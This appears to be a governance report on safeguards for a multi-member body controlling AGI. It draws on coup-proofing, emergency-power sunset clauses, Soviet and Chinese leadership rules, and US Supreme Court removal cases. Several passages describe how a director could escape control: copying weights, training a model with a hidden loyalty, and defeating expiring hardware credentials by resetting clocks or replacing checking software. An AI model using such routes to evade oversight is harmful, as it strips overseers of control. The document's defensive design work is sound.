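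Ruling parties and legislatures are too common to explain which regimes last. Between 1946 and 2008, dictatorships had a ruling party 87 percent of the time and a legislature 85 percent of the time, yet 44 percent of their leadership changes were not peaceful. In Meng's view, institutions matter only when they change who holds power, and appointing a separate defence minister does this by giving the minister resources and time to build a following. It also lets other politicians know whom to rally around if the leader breaks a promise.

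Tanzania and Guinea illustrate the difference. Both began independence with a single ruling party, a legislature and regular elections. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, appointed a vice-president and a defence minister and seldom replaced the vice-president. He retired in 1985, and the same party still governs. Guinea's Ahmed Sékou Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister empty for more than half his time in office, and the defence ministers he did appoint served less than three years on average. When he died in 1984, the army seized power and dissolved the party and the legislature. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo from 1965 to 1997, made himself defence minister.

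Across the 46 countries, Meng finds that leaders who took office in a weak position were more likely to accept constraints. Constraints made those leaders' regimes more stable but made no difference to the regimes of leaders who started out strong. Succession rules and a designated successor also made a peaceful handover more likely.

Comparing weak leaders with one another removes part of the selection problem, but those who accepted a powerful defence minister may already have had more cooperative colleagues than those who refused. The four constraints also tend to occur together, which makes the defence minister's effect hard to isolate. And a regime can last a long time under one person's control, so its survival is only indirect evidence of shared power.

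In Cameroon, a separate office produced a real rival to the president, as Meng's theory predicts, but that rival then ruled for more than forty years himself. President Ahmadou Ahidjo made Paul Biya prime minister in 1975, and a constitutional change in 1979 made the prime minister next in line for the presidency. Ahidjo resigned in 1982 but tried to keep control through the ruling party. Biya won the struggle that followed, and Ahidjo went into exile.

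### What the Soviet rule of 1964 left open

Nikita Khrushchev had been both Soviet party leader and premier since 1958. On the day the Central Committee removed him in October 1964, it resolved that one person should not hold both posts again. Leonid Brezhnev became party leader and Alexei Kosygin premier.

The rule held until the Soviet Union dissolved. Brezhnev and the three party leaders who followed him all left the premiership to someone else. At first this gave Kosygin real standing. He launched an economic reform in 1965, and he, not Brezhnev, met US president Lyndon Johnson at a summit in 1967.

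By 1972 Brezhnev was signing arms agreements with Richard Nixon, although he was neither head of state nor head of government. He had gained his lead over his colleagues mostly through appointments, because he ran the party secretariat, which managed officials' careers across the country. In 1967 the leadership replaced the head of the KGB security service with Yuri Andropov, and Brezhnev's associates became Andropov's deputies. Alexander Shelepin, a rival who had once run the KGB, lost his place in the secretariat the same year.

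Brezhnev also chaired the Defence Council, which oversaw the armed forces, and in 1977 he replaced Nikolai Podgorny as head of state. Kosygin remained premier until 1980 but had much less influence than when he started. Brezhnev never broke the rule because it covered only the premiership, and he could dominate without that office.

The rule probably did some good, since it stopped the party leader from taking direct charge of every ministry, and Brezhnev consulted others far more than Stalin had. But the colleagues who wrote it had just removed one leader and were strong enough to watch the next, which could explain both the rule and the consultation. The more useful lesson for an AGI body is about drafting, because a rule that bars the chair from also being director would leave the chair free to take over staff vetting or the data-centre guards.

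### China's military chairmanship

China's leaders came to favour combining the top posts. One person has led the party, the state and the military for most of the years since 1993. The main exception was Jiang Zemin's last two years as chair of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Snape calculates in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that different people led the party and the commission for more than a third of the three decades before Xi Jinping took over in 2012.

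Dividing the top party, state and military posts did not protect the Chinese Communist Party's formal leaders in the 1980s, because Deng Xiaoping chaired the Central Military Commission and was strong enough to help remove them. Hu Jintao later held all of these posts for most of his time in power but was not dominant, as the commission's vice-chairmen kept a great deal of autonomy.

Xi used the "chairman responsibility system" to turn the title into detailed control. China's constitution had made the chairman responsible for the state's military commission since 1982, but Snape shows that Xi added working rules from November 2012. The chairman must approve troop operations and senior appointments and dismissals, and must sign every document issued in the commission's name. He approves its meeting agendas, and vice-chairmen need his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops.

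Other rules require lower units to request instructions and report back on what they did, and inspectors check that they complied. Xi also abolished the army's four general departments, whose heads had sat on the commission and could obstruct orders, so his commands now pass more directly to the regional headquarters. In 2018 the commission sent out six teams to inspect compliance with the system itself.

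The commission had ten members besides Xi in 2012. According to Tran and Zhang (2026), in *Defense Minister Dong Jun Leading Contender for CMC Seat*, by February 2026 it had one, Zhang Shengmin, who ran the armed forces' anti-corruption investigations. Xi removed He Weidong and Miao Hua in October 2025, although both came from a network of officers he had cultivated since his years in Fujian province. In January 2026 the authorities put Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the joint staff, under investigation. The army's newspaper accused them of "seriously trampling on" the chairman responsibility system.

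Tran and Zhang relay a report that the head of the Central Guards Bureau, which protects the party's leaders, was responsible for Zhang Youxia's arrest. If so, the people guarding a senior general also had the means to detain him. A keyholder in an AGI body would face a similar danger if the chair controlled the team that secured the members' homes and devices.

A weaker leader could not have imposed such a system, so these events do not prove that the combined posts caused Xi's dominance. Snape argues that the system had weakened the commission before Zhang fell. Hu and Xi held the same three titles, and much of the difference between them lay in who controlled appointments, information and investigations. An incompatibility rule should therefore cover those powers as well as the titles.

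### When divided forces fight

Dividing security forces can make them slow to coordinate, and sometimes they fight each other. Political scientists study such divisions as part of coup-proofing, the methods rulers use to stop their own soldiers from overthrowing them. A common method is counterbalancing, in which a ruler builds a presidential guard or militia outside the army's command so that neither force can easily seize power alone.

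Erica De Bruin, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), compared security forces across countries from 1960 to 2010. Counterbalancing made coup attempts more likely to fail but no less frequent. Creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, apparently because officers who resented losing influence acted while they still could.

Rival security forces can end up fighting each other, as they did in Sudan. President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces, a militia under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, partly as a counterweight to the army. But Dagalo joined the generals who overthrew al-Bashir in 2019. In April 2023, after a dispute over how soon the militia should merge into the army, the two forces began a civil war that drove more than ten million people from their homes.

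Division can also make forces worse at their ordinary work. Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), describes how Saddam Hussein restricted training and kept units from communicating with each other to prevent a coup. Iraq fought poorly against Iran under these restrictions, but the selected units in which he relaxed them after 1986 fought much better. Because the leader and the enemy stayed the same, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between countries. Sheena Greitens, in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), finds that rival secret police agencies gathered poorer intelligence and used more violence.

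This research is a strong reason not to give an AGI body two competing armed forces or two security teams with the same job. It applies less directly to an incompatibility rule, which can give separate people separate jobs. For example, the inspector who keeps the usage logs does not need guards, and they do not need to read the logs. But a thief could copy model weights quickly, so the people responsible for logs, guards and shutdown would have to practise working together.

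The grade for incompatibility rules is *contested*. Meng's results depend on how strong the leader was at the start, and the Soviet rule stayed in place while Brezhnev gained power by other routes. Iraq and China under Deng show that the person who commands the security forces can dominate a colleague who holds the higher office.

### Dividing the jobs in an AGI body

In an AGI body, some routine technical jobs would carry the kind of power that command of the army or secret police carries in a state. A director who held any of these jobs could pressure members or act without them.

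| Job | What a director could do with it | Who could do it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the weights | Copy a model for private use, or lock members out | A security chief whom the full body appoints for a fixed term |
| Vetting staff | Withdraw clearance from a member's advisers | Each constituency, to a shared standard |
| Keeping usage logs | Read members' queries and delete the director's own | An inspector who reports to all the members |
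| Operating shutdown switches | Keep a forbidden system running | Several people outside the director's staff |

The director would still tell the systems what to do, within limits set by the members. Giving all four of the other jobs to one security chief would recreate Saddam's position under al-Bakr, so those jobs need at least two or three holders. None of the holders should depend on the director for their job or budget.

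Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious threat to a model's security, because they may have or demand permission to bypass the safeguards. Its report on coups therefore recommends security that binds even the most senior insiders. Several people would have to approve access to any version of a model without guardrails, and the system would log each use. Separate teams would write the rules for a model's behaviour, turn them into training data and run the training. Someone confined to one team would find it harder to insert a hidden loyalty, though Forethought concedes that two people could still conspire to write and approve harmful code.

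The report also proposes taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. If each of nine members kept a copy of the fingerprint, any of them with access to the stored model could check it without trusting the security chief. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty inserted during training, so members would also need independent auditors with access to the training data and code.

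For military systems, Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough AI to stage a coup. That may be a small share, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. If a tenth of a country's autonomous weapons were enough, dividing control equally would require at least 11 commanders, or at least 31 to guard against any three of them conspiring.

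Dividing the weapons among 31 officers achieves little if all 31 must obey the same president. Forethought suggests requiring joint approval for orders to large groups of weapons, so that requirement would have to bind the president too. In the United States, this would conflict with the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. It would also slow the response to a real attack, so a government might accept the requirement for operations at home but reject it for war abroad.

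The early history of nuclear weapons suggests that such a split would come under pressure. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission, which took custody of America's atomic bombs while the armed forces prepared to use them. President Truman rejected the military's request to take over the stockpile in 1948, but the Korean War led him to transfer nine bombs to the Air Force in 1951. By the late 1960s the military held all the finished weapons. Officers had argued that separate custody would cause delays in an emergency, and an AGI body's director could make the same argument about custody of the weights.

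### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, US President Trump brought AI policy and intelligence closer together by choosing Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton would now also oversee broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

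The other leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is not a multi-key body, because Trump chose all four leaders and Congress has given it no authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

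The Super Intelligence Force divides its work according to its officials' existing interests. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September. Michael will build the system through which companies report hacks, security breaches and other incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. He works at the Pentagon, which is also a major user of AI, so an official from a customer would design how the government learns of failures.

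Clayton has further powers as intelligence director. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, tells the director to end contracts for intelligence systems with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It also tells the director, the defence and energy secretaries and the head of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships to protect AI companies' technology, which may include help with vetting staff. One official therefore leads discussions of AI policy, can end some of the companies' government contracts and may help to screen their employees.

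The agency that tests models is close to the same chain of command. Under another order in June, the NSA runs classified tests to decide which models pose national security and cyber risks, according to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing*. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and Clayton oversees its intelligence work. Companies submit their models voluntarily, which limits how much the tests can be used to pressure them.

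The June memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend. This is reasonable, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a battle, but it removes one outside check on a commander who misuses the system. A country that adopted the same policy for AGI would need to give a shutdown switch to someone else outside the chain of command, such as a court or a legislative committee.

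These arrangements do not give Clayton command of any company's models, and there is no public evidence of misuse. The force could still set a precedent for a later AGI project. At a meeting on October 15, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Its leaders also agreed at the meeting to ask the president's science advisers for a report on risks that include "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Those advisers could recommend separating the jobs before the government has any AGI to control.

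## Emergency powers that expire

Even a body that divides these jobs well will sometimes face a crisis that leaves no time for nine members to meet, such as a theft of model weights or an attack with another country's AI. Its founders may therefore let the chair or the director act alone for a time, which gives that leader a lawful way to bypass the other keyholders. The usual safeguard is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it.

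A sunset clause ends emergency powers when members can't agree to renew them. Suppose every decision needs six of nine keys. The chair and three loyalists want to keep the chair's emergency powers, three members want to end them, and two are undecided or afraid to vote. If the powers last until the body repeals them, they continue, because the opponents have only three keys and would have only five even if the other two joined them. If the powers lapse after 30 days unless six members renew them, they end, because the chair's side has only four keys.

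An expiry clause's effect depends on who can declare an emergency, who can renew it, what majority they need, how often they must vote, and what the holder of the powers may not do before they expire. Most constitutions leave some of this open. About 90 percent have emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). The head of state could declare an emergency in 59 percent of these in 1950 and 81 percent in 2017. The share that set a time limit and let only the legislature extend it rose from just under 19 percent in 1979 to 36 percent in 2017. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, argues that drafters have given far more thought to how emergencies begin than to how they must end.

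### From Rome to South Africa

In the Roman Republic, a consul could name a dictator for a particular task, such as a war or a revolt, usually at the Senate's request. The dictator outranked every other official but could serve for only six months, and by custom was expected to resign sooner if the task was finished. Nobody could appoint themselves or extend their own term. Romans used the office dozens of times in the three centuries before 202 BC, and no dictator in that period turned it into permanent rule.

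The office then lay unused for 120 years. In 82 BC Sulla won a civil war and became dictator under a new law that set no time limit. He resigned voluntarily within about three years. Julius Caesar served as dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, was later given the office for ten years, and in 44 BC was given it for life. Earlier dictators had mostly led citizens who went home after a campaign, and other aristocrats could match their power. Sulla and Caesar commanded veterans who relied on their general for land and money. The office's long success before Sulla may therefore owe as much to the balance of power as to the six-month limit.

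Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that broke the constitution. The Act was to lapse after four years, or sooner if another government took office. It also protected the existence of both chambers of parliament and the powers of the president. But the cabinet banned all parties except the Nazis that July and abolished the upper chamber in 1934, and Hitler took over the presidency when Paul von Hindenburg died that August. When the Act came up for renewal in 1937, only the Reichstag could refuse, and the Nazis had selected its deputies. The deputies renewed the Act then and again in 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943. It lasted as long as an earlier decree that had suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire and had no expiry date.

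In the United States, presidents can renew their own emergencies. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933 (Little, History.com). The Act ended those four and made new ones expire after a year unless the president renewed them. It also let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). Both chambers voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and its supporters were short of two-thirds (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*).

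A declaration under the Act makes 137 statutory powers available, by one count (Goitein, 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). Some let the president take over communications facilities or freeze people's assets without a judge's approval. To keep them for another year, the president only has to issue a notice. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency declared after the September 11, 2001 attacks for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

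The annual deadline has almost never ended an emergency. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records what happened to each one up to June 2026. Of the first 33, declared between November 1979 and September 2001, presidents revoked 22 by order, replacing several with new ones, and were still renewing nine. One from 1980 seems never to have been renewed or ended. Only one ended because its year ran out, and a newer emergency already covered the same property.

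A deadline did bind Trump when renewal was up to Congress. In August 2025 he took control of Washington's police under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. Goitein reports that Trump threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control, although none of the 137 powers available in such an emergency covers the city's police. Congress did not extend the takeover, and it ended in September. By then the mayor had promised to keep working with federal forces, so Trump gave up less control than the takeover's end suggests.

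South Africa has the strictest of these rules on paper. Under section 37 of its 1996 constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last no more than three months. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs 60 percent, after a public debate. Courts can rule on whether the emergency is valid, and the constitution lists rights that the government may not suspend even during an emergency.

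No South African government has used section 37. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend it by a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it lasted just over two years. It gave the government narrower powers than a state of emergency, but ministers could still close businesses and confine people to their homes. Under section 37, the governing African National Congress, which held 57.5 percent of the seats, would have needed other parties' votes for every extension after the first.

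### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, took South Africa's rule further in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). After a terrorist attack, a president could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. Extending it another two months would take 60 percent of the votes, the two months after that 70 percent, and every later period 80 percent. Ackerman calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator".

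The rising majority gives a president a reason to behave well from the first day, because continuing the emergency will soon require the opposition's votes. It also prevents an emergency from becoming routine while a fifth of legislators object. Ackerman would give opposition members most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that they know enough to judge it.

On a nine-member body, the four steps would require five, six, seven and eight keys. The last column below shows the chair's chance of winning each vote if each of the other eight members independently has a 50 percent chance of voting with the chair out of fear.

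| Renewal | Share needed | Keys needed | Keys that can stop it | Chair's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than 50% | 5 | 5 | 64% |
| Second | 60% | 6 | 4 | 36% |
| Third | 70% | 7 | 3 | 14% |
| Later | 80% | 8 | 2 | 4% |

If the body normally needs six keys to act, an emergency scale that starts at five keys is too low. A chair who could not find six members to approve a deployment could declare an emergency and approve it with five. The scale would have to start at six keys or more.

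Critics have objected to the powers as well as the voting rule. Ackerman would let the government detain suspects for weeks without the evidence courts normally require. David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, replied that detaining people without evidence is wrong however many legislators vote for it. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), by Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, opposed setting up any separate legal regime for emergencies.

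Requiring a high majority also gives a few members a lot of leverage. At the last step, two of nine could end the response to an ongoing attack, or demand favours for their votes. The body could reply that a threat that has lasted six months is no longer a surprise, and that members can deal with it through their ordinary procedures. That reply is weaker if those procedures are deadlocked.

The bigger weakness is that a leader may not need the later votes. A president could let one emergency lapse and declare another on slightly different facts, or use a different statute, as South Africa's government did. Scher and colleagues' treaty has the same gap, because its Director-General can reissue a 30-day rule change after it lapses. Founders could close this gap by capping the total time under emergency powers, for example at 60 days in any year, whatever the stated reason.

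The ARTICLE ONE Act, a simpler American proposal, would have required congressional approval for any national emergency to last beyond 30 days. It passed committees in both chambers in 2024 with one vote against, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, but never became law. After the 2026 midterms, Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) urged the new Congress to try again. The proposals include short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer review by courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Any such law would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers.

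### Whether emergencies cause democratic decline

Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) found in *Autocratization by Decree* that democracies are 75 percent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. For example, if a democracy had a 4 percent chance of starting to decline in a normal year, it would have a 7 percent chance in a year with an emergency.

They measured decline with ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which draws on more than 3,000 country experts, and matched these to records of declared emergencies. They described an earlier version of the analysis in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). That version controlled for economic development and inequality and found an increase of 59 percent. Both versions found an increase, but its size depends on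 choices in the analysis.

The comparison cannot show that emergency powers caused the decline. A leader who already wants to rule alone has more reason to declare an emergency, and the riot or coup attempt that prompts one may itself damage democracy. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) provides direct evidence of the first problem. During the pandemic, states where democracy was already weakening were more likely to notify treaty bodies that they were suspending human rights obligations.

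Natural disasters help separate these explanations because leaders don't choose them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found no link between natural disasters and democratic decline. Emergencies that governments declared over domestic, man-made events did precede decline. If extra powers were enough to corrupt any government, decline should follow both kinds of emergency. The difference suggests that political conflict and the leader's aims matter a great deal, although disaster powers may also be narrower and easier to give up.

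In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more common under autocratic governments. Among emergencies that followed domestic events, unlawful declarations were more likely where the constitution allowed governments to declare an emergency for more reasons.

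The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparison of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey concludes that emergency measures sped up democratic decline in all five. From 2015, Hungary's government operated under successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, and it often used emergency powers for unrelated purposes. But the institute chose only countries where democracy had declined, so the study cannot show how often emergencies end harmlessly, and the institute acknowledges that many do.

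The most plausible reading is that emergencies mainly attract leaders who already want more power, and then help them get it faster. An expiry date can only address the second effect. Peltz also found less abuse where courts were independent, opposition parties could investigate the government and the emergency rules were well designed. This is encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of expiry dates from that of the other rules.

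Sunset clauses are graded *contested*. Nobody has measured the effect of an expiry date separately from the strength of the leader it limits, and the historical cases conflict. The evidence against letting the holder of emergency powers renew them alone is much clearer, since American presidents have used such renewals to keep emergencies in force for decades. Ackerman's full scale of rising majorities for renewal is *untested*.

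### What an expiry date cannot undo

Turkey's state of emergency expired in July 2018, but by then President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan no longer needed it. He had declared it for three months after the failed coup of 2016, and parliament had extended it seven times. In April 2017, with the emergency in force and many opponents in prison, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that moved the prime minister's powers to the president. Erdoğan still governs under them. Some constitutions forbid amendments during an emergency, and Bjørnskov and Voigt find that 15 percent forbid dissolving the legislature during one.

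An AGI body would face a worse version of this problem. A government can release prisoners when an emergency ends, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy of a leaked model. A director with 21 days of sole authority could copy the weights, train a successor with a hidden loyalty, or use the model to find flaws in other countries' computer systems, and would keep the results after the authority expired. Shorter periods help only a little, because copying the weights might take hours. They do leave less time for AI to advance. At the pace METR has measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete would more than triple during Rome's six months and grow by about 14 percent in South Africa's 21 days.

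Limits on what the director can do during an emergency could therefore matter more than when the emergency ends. The simplest rule lets one person stop things quickly but keeps the normal threshold for irreversible actions.

| Act during an emergency | What would remain after expiry | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training or use | A delay | The director may order it alone for a few days |
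| Running an existing model on a named task | Its outputs, and any flaws it found | Two other members must agree, and inspectors log every query |
| Copying or moving weights | Copies that nobody can count | Six keys, as usual |
| Training a model or changing its goals | The new model | Six keys, as usual |
| Replacing members or changing the renewal rules | A new majority | Forbidden until the emergency ends |

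Some emergencies would call for an irreversible act. If another country's AI were disabling power stations, the best defence might be to deploy a new model within hours. A body could do this and still keep its six-key rule for deployment if six members could vote remotely at short notice, which would require secure links and a deputy for every keyholder. A vote would still be slower than an order from one commander, and the founders would have to accept that delay.

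A leader could also misuse the power to pause by halting the safety team's tests or shutting down systems that other members use. Deleting the only copy of a model is irreversible, so the power to stop a system should not include the power to destroy it.

Members who vote on a renewal must also know whether the danger is real. If the director's own systems produce every report on the threat, a false alarm could get the powers renewed repeatedly, even if no member acts out of fear or loyalty. The inspector who keeps the usage logs could give members a separate account. The renewal rules would be safest in the founding treaty. *State of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov and Voigt, leaves ordinary statutes out of its data because governments can change them too easily once a crisis starts, and a body's internal rules have the same weakness.

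Members also need a way to end an emergency early. In South Korea in 2024, even a one-week sunset clause would have been far too slow. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law late on December 3 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Staff and protesters slowed the soldiers, and 190 of the 300 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution required Yoon to comply, and he did so within about six hours of the declaration.

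### Founding agreements with an end date

A whole institution can be temporary too. MacAskill argues that major new bodies, including any that govern superintelligence projects, should have reauthorisation clauses that require fresh approval after a set period. Founders who write rules in a hurry are bound to make mistakes, and a government may accept poor terms for five years that it would refuse permanently.

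MacAskill's example is Intelsat, whose interim agreements of 1964 favoured the United States but obliged it to convene talks on permanent ones. This promise helped win over the other members. The committee that ran Intelsat delivered its required report on the options in December 1968, and the talks opened two months later. Forethought describes three rounds of conferences before members settled the text in May 1971. Two-thirds of the members had signed by the end of 1972, and the 1971 treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, took effect in February 1973. It gave every country one vote in a new Assembly of Parties, which decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

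The interim agreement had no sunset clause. Members aimed to have permanent terms in force by the start of 1970, but the talks overran and the interim terms continued for another three years. The United States benefited from those terms and could have prolonged the talks further. Intelsat therefore shows that a dominant member may keep a promise to renegotiate, but not what happens when one refuses. The Intelsat for AGI would be vulnerable to such a refusal because its interim treaty has a deadline but no penalty for missing it.

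A true sunset clause would need a rule for what happens to the weights. If the treaty lapsed and the body dissolved, the country with the data centres would keep the models, so it could get sole control by refusing to renew. A safer default would keep the body running with fewer powers. After the deadline, it could guard the weights and run safety tests, but it could not start training runs or deploy anything new until members agreed on new terms. Every member, including the host, would then lose something by stalling. The host might still ignore the freeze, so the other members would want their shares of the encryption key to keep working after the treaty lapsed.

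### Access that lapses automatically

A legal deadline on emergency powers works only if people stop obeying the holder when it passes. Engineers could add a technical deadline. The data centre's hardware would need a digital credential to run a powerful model, and the credential would have an expiry date and be signed by at least six of the nine keyholders. When it expired, the chips would stop running the model until at least six keyholders signed a new one. A director who wanted to stay in control would then have to break the system instead of just ignoring the deadline.

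Websites already use credentials that expire. Each secure site has a certificate that lasts a few months at most, and browsers warn visitors away once it has expired. Companies regularly take their own sites offline by forgetting to renew one. A similar mistake could switch off an AI system that a hospital or an air-defence network depended on, so an AGI body would need early warnings and perhaps a gradual reduction in access before it ends completely.

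The comparison fails when the restricted person owns the machine. Someone who controls the data centre could reset its clock, replace the software that checks the credential, or move the weights to chips that don't check it. Tamper-resistant hardware would make this harder, but a government with time and skilled engineers might still succeed. Governments may also refuse to let allies switch off systems their own armed forces use, just as the White House's June memorandum already bars companies from doing so.

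Expiring credentials for AGI are untested, because no keyholders have used them to restrain a leader who controlled the hardware. A body could learn a good deal before it has AGI by giving engineers full access to one of its data centres and asking them to keep a model running after its credential expires.

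## Protecting members from the leader, and the power to remove the leader

A deadline on a director's authority works only if the keyholders dare to let that authority expire. They need to know that nobody can dismiss them for refusing consent. They also need a way to dismiss the director and enforce the dismissal, in case the director ignores the deadline.

US law on dismissing members changed sharply in June 2026. Until then, it rested on two Supreme Court cases. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss a postmaster. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it held that Congress could bar presidents from dismissing FTC commissioners except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress later gave dozens of agencies similar protection.

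### The commissioner who lost her seat

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by a vote of 6 to 3. Rebecca Slaughter was one of two Democratic FTC commissioners Trump fired in March 2025. He did not accuse her of misconduct but told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held that he could fire her for that reason.

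Chief Justice John Roberts based the ruling on accountability. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot run the government alone. Officials who help are using the president's power, so they must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. If a commission can defy the president, voters don't know whom to blame for its mistakes. Roberts added that protected commissions do not escape politics, because they often come to depend on Congress instead.

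Much of this argument applies to multi-key bodies in general. In the 1780s most American states had governors who could act only with a council's consent, and some delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted a council instead of a president. Roberts recounts that the framers rejected the idea because a group acts slowly and makes it harder to tell which member is at fault.

In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that accountability to the president is just one value, alongside stability and impartiality. Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC. They chose its chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss a commissioner for real misconduct, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next.

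Sotomayor also argued that other safeguards lose their effect once a president can dismiss members freely. Staggered terms delay such a president only until the Senate confirms replacements. The president can also get around a limit on party membership by firing the other party's members, cut long terms short, and in the extreme case fire everyone except the chair. The FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled.

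Roberts's argument relies on voters being able to punish a president who misuses power. That assumption is reasonable for an agency that polices advertising and mergers, but much less so for a body that exists partly to stop a leader from using AGI to escape elections.

### The governor who kept hers

On the same day, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she fought her dismissal. Trump had announced in August 2025 that he was firing her, five days after a housing regulator publicly accused her of mortgage fraud. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111-year history.

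The Court decided the case on procedure. Governors have fixed terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause", which under older case law requires notice and a chance to respond. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so, but not to a trial, and a president could take her answer in writing.

The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations were sufficient cause. The government wanted a definition that covered any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness, while Cook wanted one limited to grounds such as neglect of duty and malfeasance. Roberts chose a standard between the two, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. He reasoned that if any alleged misstep were enough, the threat of removal would weigh on governors when they voted. A chair who could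 dismiss members of an AGI body would gain influence over their votes in the same way.

Cook also benefited from being able to keep working during her lawsuit. The Court held that judges may keep a governor in office while a lawsuit is pending if the governor is likely to win. Slaughter was out of office for most of her case because the justices had suspended the order reinstating her. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that results in other cases have varied. The justices kept two other officials out of their jobs, but let Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, stay in hers without ruling on the merits.

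Trump soon tried again. In August 2026 the White House told Cook that he was considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. This time it asked for her response first. Irwin (2026), in *Fed governor Lisa Cook*, reports that her lawyers answered on August 26 and called the error "an entirely inadvertent oversight". She was still on the board in November. The right to respond has therefore kept her on the board for more than a year after his first attempt, but a president who follows every step could still dismiss her if the courts accept the allegations as cause.

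The grade for protecting members against dismissal is *supported under conditions*. Cook and the Latvian central bank governor both kept their posts when their governments wanted them out, but both depended on a court that the government did not control. Slaughter's case shows how much protection members lose when the court withdraws its support.

### What the rulings mean for an AGI board

A US board modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would probably have no protection from the president. Sotomayor lists that commission among the agencies that the ruling is likely to put under presidential control. A board that approved training runs in a government AGI project would be at least as exposed, because it would direct a programme of great military importance. The Court accepts that investigating and giving advice need not involve executive power, so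 a board that did only those things might be safe, but its members would not hold keys.

Forethought's suggestion that the legislature approve removals has even worse prospects in the United States, because the Supreme Court struck down almost the same rule in *Myers*. Sotomayor reads *Myers* narrowly, but even she accepts that Congress may not give itself part of the power to dismiss. Other countries could still adopt the rule.

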